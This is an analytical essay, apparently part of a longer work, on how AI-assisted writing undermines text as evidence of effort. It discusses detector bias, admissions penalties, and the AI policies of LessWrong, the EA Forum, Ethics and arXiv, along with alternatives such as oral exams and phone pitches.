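Suppose an engineer with dyslexia spends two evenings on a report. She dictates it, has a model tidy the sentences and compares every line with what she meant. A colleague who writes easily types a similar report in forty minutes. A reader who takes signs of AI use as evidence of laziness will think less of the engineer than of her colleague, though she worked several times as long.

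Second-language writers may face the same problem even when they use no AI. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors flagged more than half as AI-generated on average. As *Who Wrote This?* notes, the detectors were more likely to classify the essays as human-written after an AI had polished them, so a student could have avoided an accusation by using AI.

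The best current detectors may have largely overcome this fault. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on applications from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants or people who had taken an English test more often than others. But in 2025, 69% of international applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI, compared with 39% of American applicants. So a penalty for AI prose affects a larger share of international applicants, even if the detector wrongly flags both groups equally often.

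The officers did seem to penalise AI-written essays. Among applicants with similar records and equally good essays, each AI-written essay was associated with a 2.6 percentage point lower chance of admission. The programme had banned AI, so applicants who broke the rule can't easily complain. But Isley and colleagues found that the officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, after controlling for quality and for whether AI had really written them. Many of these suspicions were wrong, so applicants who were suspected but wrote their own essays do have grounds to complain.

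Someone who values effort can accept all this, because the objection is to judging effort from the text alone. A reader who knows the writer can often judge it more accurately, as the daughter could with her friend's apology. An admissions officer reading a stranger's essay doesn't know the writer, and may mistake talent for hard work.

### Typos and other rough edges

Now that polished prose is easy to produce, some people have begun to treat typos, missing capitals and abrupt sentences as signs of a human writer. Others avoid em dashes in case readers think a machine wrote the text. These cues can work for a while. Suppose 60% of emails written by people contain a typo, but only 5% of those written by machines do. A typo then makes the odds that a person wrote the email 12 times higher.

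But anyone using a model can ask it to add a typo, or add one by hand in a second. Once 60% of machine-written emails contain typos too, readers can't use typos to tell people from machines. In Spence's terms, typos no longer separate the two, because both can make them equally easily. Meanwhile, people who proofread carefully come under suspicion, and some may start leaving mistakes in. The contractions and family stories in Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman's experiments had the same weakness, because the researchers could select AI text for the features that readers trusted.

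Disguising a whole style is harder than adding a typo. Joos and colleagues told models to fit a post to LinkedIn, sometimes adding that it shouldn't sound like AI. The added instruction didn't help. Readers spotted 45% of the posts written with it and 41% of those written without it. The frequent users of models in Russell and colleagues' experiment also recognized deliberately disguised text. But a developer can change the many features of a model's style in the next version, as the detectors that missed Muse-Glimmer show.

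What a sentence says can be good evidence of who wrote it even if the wording is rough, as with the friend's memory of the father making every beginner capsize.

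## What can communities do when a text no longer shows the work behind it?

People who run a forum, journal or archive can't expect every reader to work out who wrote a text and how carefully. They can set rules for writers or ask for evidence other than the text. The rules differ mainly because communities are trying to protect different things.

### A minimum amount of work

LessWrong adopted its first policy on language models in March 2025. As a rough guideline, it asked people who wrote with a model's help to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, enough to read the text several times and edit it substantially. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, which had proposed something similar, argues that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it, because anyone who wants a model's unimproved answer can ask the model themselves.

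By that standard, a 1,000-word post needs 20 minutes of work. One person might read it in four minutes, so six readers together would spend more time on it than the writer did. Moderators can't see how long somebody worked, so in practice they enforced a different part of the policy, which told writers to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. When LessWrong replaced the policy in 2026, the moderators admitted that this had amounted to a ban on using models, and that they had applied it fairly consistently to new members but very inconsistently to established ones.

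### Marking the model's words

The 2026 policy is meant to protect testimony. Members put a model's text in marked blocks that name the model, so that readers can take everything outside the blocks as the author's own word. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised belongs in a block even if a person edited it afterwards. A person's own text can stay outside if a model only edited it lightly or helped with the research. Software rejects posts with too much model-like text outside the blocks, including posts by established members. The policy doesn't depend on TsviBT's claim that no mind stands behind a model's text.

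The blocks work well for a post that quotes a page of a model's analysis, but badly for sentences that a writer and a model have revised in turn. One member objected that good joint writing almost never divides into human blocks and AI blocks. The moderators replied that they were considering finer labels, but that authors and readers would have to learn each new category. For now, a passage that a model drafted and a person heavily edited goes in a block labelled as joint work.

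Members also worried that readers would skip anything in a block. One hoped that people would use the blocks without hesitation, "because then I'll know who to ignore". Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wanted to show that including a model's text is fine. He thought conspicuous blocks would discourage people from using them, so he made them subtle, with a different font and small markers at the start and end. Several readers then couldn't tell where the model's text stopped, and one nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule before noticing the block in it. Another moderator would have preferred something closer to a quotation, which nobody could mistake for the author's words.

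A more conspicuous label would inform readers better but give writers more reason to leave it off. One member suggested labelling the human-written sections instead, which would feel less like a punishment. That might help while few people used the label, but once most human writers did, readers would assume that a model had written everything else.

The policy also doesn't cover whether a model helped to find the facts, which one member said was far more important to know than whether it helped with the wording. The moderators had singled out a LessWrong post about solar storms, researched with a model's help, as especially worth reading. A reader then reported an expert's opinion that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the post conceded that it probably had too many errors, but thought critics were mistaken to focus on the use of a model. That position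 is consistent with a policy about testimony, because an author who passes on a model's mistake in good faith is still saying what they believe, even though readers who trust them will be misled.

### Labels that authors don't control

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. At first, it required authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. According to the EA Forum (2026), the rule failed in two ways. People who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added needless disclosures. And some low-effort AI posts began by stating that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text, a claim anyone can make without doing the work.

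In July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels. The detector Pangram scans each post, and the site adds "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written", "~Entirely AI Written" or no label. The moderators had found Pangram "remarkably accurate" when they used it to check disclosures. But it can make mistakes, especially on text from new models, so they use broad categories, accept that some posts with a little AI writing will go unlabeled, and let authors dispute a label.

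Preferring missed labels to wrong ones makes sense, because a wrong label can make readers distrust an honest author. However, readers may assume that a person wrote every word of an unlabeled post. Authors can see their label before publishing by saving a draft, which gives an honest author time to appeal but also lets a careless one reword the post until the label disappears.

One reader objected that the forum was focusing on the wrong thing. Someone can describe a model's faulty research in their own words without getting a label, while someone who checks the reasoning and reworks every paragraph with a model may get one. Another reader replied that they came half for good ideas and half for contact with other people's minds. Members can vote down bad research, this reader said, but they can't tell from a text whose words they are reading. This reply justifies the label as information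 about who composed the words, but anyone who treats it as a warning about quality will sometimes be wrong for the reason the first reader gave.

### Credit and responsibility

In December 2025, the philosophy journal *Ethics* posted an AI policy that is mostly about honesty over whose work a paper contains. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* explains that an AI can't be an author or co-author, because authors must take moral and legal responsibility for what they assert. Authors who present a model's sentences or objections as their own commit plagiarism. Naming the model may not be enough, since it may have learned the objection from a philosopher's work. The author may then have to find and credit that philosopher.

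Douglas Portmore, the editor of *Ethics*, suggested in an earlier draft of the journal's AI policy that authors acknowledge AI editing as they would a copyeditor's help, according to Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*. When readers asked about the final policy, he said that someone who uses ChatGPT to fix an awkward sentence, even without acknowledging it, isn't taking credit for anyone else's work. One reader objected that rewording can slightly change what a sentence means. LessWrong was concerned about the same risk, which a policy about credit doesn't address. The University of Chicago Press, which publishes the journal, is much stricter with its book authors and forbids them to use AI to write or rewrite text or to generate arguments.

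The philosopher Martin Peterson asked what would happen if an argument were so complex that only an AI could check it. He pointed out that medical researchers can use AI to develop a vaccine, and nobody complains as long as they disclose it. A philosopher could also disclose the AI's help without listing it as an author, but would then be responsible for a step they couldn't follow. The policy also relies on authors to be honest. The editors may ban people who break it, but one commenter asked how they planned to identify AI use.

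### When the only aim is good content

Some readers oppose such measures. A LessWrong member said they would want to read an entirely AI-written post if it was as valuable as a human one. One reply was that the model-written posts people submit are much worse on average, and that readers can get such text themselves by giving a model a prompt that suits them, while human writing is comparatively scarce. The point about averages depends on how good the models are. The moderator Raemon's reason will last longer, because somebody always has to find out whether each post is good. Even a true post isn't good enough if moderators have to spend a lot of attention establishing that it's true.

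The preprint server arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review, has this problem on a far larger scale. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that before AI, people could produce papers only so fast, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few who went far beyond the usual pace. As a stopgap, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once since 1 October 2026.

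The limit protects the moderators' time. It applies equally to papers written with and without AI, so it needs no detector and gives authors no reason to hide their use of AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which delayed other people's work by days or weeks.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of published science depend on moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The objection is strongest for someone who can produce three good papers a month. But moderators' time was already limited, and without a limit on submissions, careful authors queue behind the most prolific ones. Telescoper (2026) points out that large teams can easily get round the limit, because it applies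 only to the person who submits the paper. It also doesn't curb growth from more people submitting one paper each.

arXiv also suspends authors for a year if their papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of references to papers that don't exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This tests whether anyone checked the paper, whoever wrote it. It is a low bar, since an author could check the references and nothing else.

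### Substitutes for written effort

Communities can also ask for something that is harder to hand over to a model, though each alternative to written effort has its own drawbacks. In 2026 Hanna Raskin, founder of the publication The Food Section, stopped accepting story ideas by email and told writers to phone her. She told Kunova (2026), in *Why one food editor is making writers pick up the phone*, that the number of AI-written pitches had become "unmanageable".

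| Substitute | What it can prove | What it costs | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or supervised task | The applicant can answer questions or do the work without help | The employer's time with each applicant | People who can't take time off or who freeze under pressure |
| Oral examination | The student understands the subject | The examiner's time, and anonymous marking | Students who stammer, are very anxious or speak the language less well |
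| Pitch by telephone | The writer can explain the story and answer questions about it | The editor has to be free when the writer rings | Deaf writers and people in distant time zones |
| Known name | The person has done good work before | Almost nothing | Newcomers |
| Personal recommendation | Someone in the field is willing to vouch for the person | The recommender's time and perhaps reputation | People who know nobody in the field |

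ArtsJournal's *Prove You’re Human* describes a live voice as something a machine "can't cheaply fake". This may not stay true, because AI systems can already hold spoken conversations and a caller can read out a model's answers. But Raskin can question callers, so a call tests their knowledge better than an email ever did, though it doesn't show who will write the article.

Interviews are too slow to replace applications completely. A typical coding job on Freelancer.com gets about 29 applications, so talking to every applicant for 15 minutes would take more than seven hours. An employer would have to choose a few people to interview, probably by price and reputation, and a capable newcomer might never be picked. Oral exams need not take longer than marking the essays they replace. Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, and so does marking 200 essays at the same rate.

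Readers with too much to read are tempted to rely on known names and recommendations because that takes the least time. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field; before that, an institutional email address had been enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor, but someone working alone may have nobody to ask. arXiv had already stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review elsewhere. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, quoted by MEXC, objected that young people, and people without much computing power or an experienced institution, write a disproportionate share of such papers.

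Charging a fee for each submission would discourage people from sending hundreds of careless ones, but whether a fee deters someone also depends on how much money they have. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, closed it to new stories in February 2023 after a flood of submissions written with ChatGPT. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) reports that he was unwilling to charge for submissions because too many genuine authors would lose out.

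### What institutions are likely to restore

A text can serve several purposes, so people can agree to require it without agreeing why. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour argue that AI exposes these disagreements, because whatever replaces the text may serve one purpose and not the others. They predict that institutions will restore the evidence that evaluators need and neglect what writing did for the writer. A teacher or employer who can no longer judge people by their writing has an immediate problem. A novice who misses years of practice may not notice the loss, and has little say in what replaces the writing.

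They also expect some institutions to decide that only the text mattered. Hospitals, for example, are adopting AI systems that write doctors' notes. If a note is only a record, it just needs to be accurate. But writing notes also makes trainees combine scattered facts and commit to an assessment, and they lose that practice when an AI system writes the notes for them.

The forum and archive rules fit the prediction fairly well, since they protect readers and moderators. They can also help writers by accident. One LessWrong member said it was helping them think clearly to have to work out how much of a sentence was theirs and how much was Claude's.

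For the student essay, the prediction is plausible but not inevitable. A university that replaces essays with oral exams can again find out what students understand. Students also learn something by preparing for the exam, but they no longer practise building a long argument and revising it when it fails. A university might instead keep the essay and question students about it. That would catch students who submitted a model's essay unread, but not those who had a model write the essay and then studied it until they could defend it. To make sure students practise, teachers would have to set aside supervised time for writing. They have some reason to, because their job is to educate students as well as grade them.

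Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe a proposal for mathematics in which universities would award PhDs mainly for expertise that candidates demonstrate in a rigorous defence, even if AI had produced the results. Candidates would still learn under supervision and the defence would provide evidence of their expertise, but a thesis would no longer have to be their own discovery. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have publicly questioned whether mathematicians will still get the training that came from looking for solutions as AI supplies more of them. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that people who lose such training in other fields may have nobody so influential to speak for them.

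Public comments to regulators are a harder case, because the people who write them aren't doing so to learn or to be assessed. US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received millions of automated comments while it was reconsidering net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Some scripts submitted comments in the names of people who had taken no part.

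Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe two views of the harm done by automated comments. If comments matter because of the information and arguments in them, automation is mainly a nuisance. If a comment also shows that a citizen cared enough to write, a script destroys that evidence. Suppose 10,000 people write that providers will slow down rival video services. The agency learns the argument and that 10,000 people took the trouble to make it. If a script sends the same comments, the agency learns only the argument. The first view understates the harm, because some of the information in comments is testimony. If a comment says "My provider slowed down my calls", the agency needs to know that a real customer had that experience.

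An agency doesn't have to count comments as votes, so it could group the duplicates and answer each argument once. That would give it what it needs to write the rule, but citizens who wrote their own comments would lose a way to show they cared. This fits Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's prediction that the evaluator's needs come first, but they don't trace what the commission changed afterwards, so the case doesn't confirm it.

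Checking commenters' identities would make it harder for scripts to use other people's names. It wouldn't show whether a commenter had thought about the rule, and it might deter an employee who wants to criticise their own company. An agency that wanted to know how much people cared could also hold public meetings. Attending one takes an evening and can't be done by a script, but some people who care wouldn't be able to come, such as parents with nobody to look after their children.
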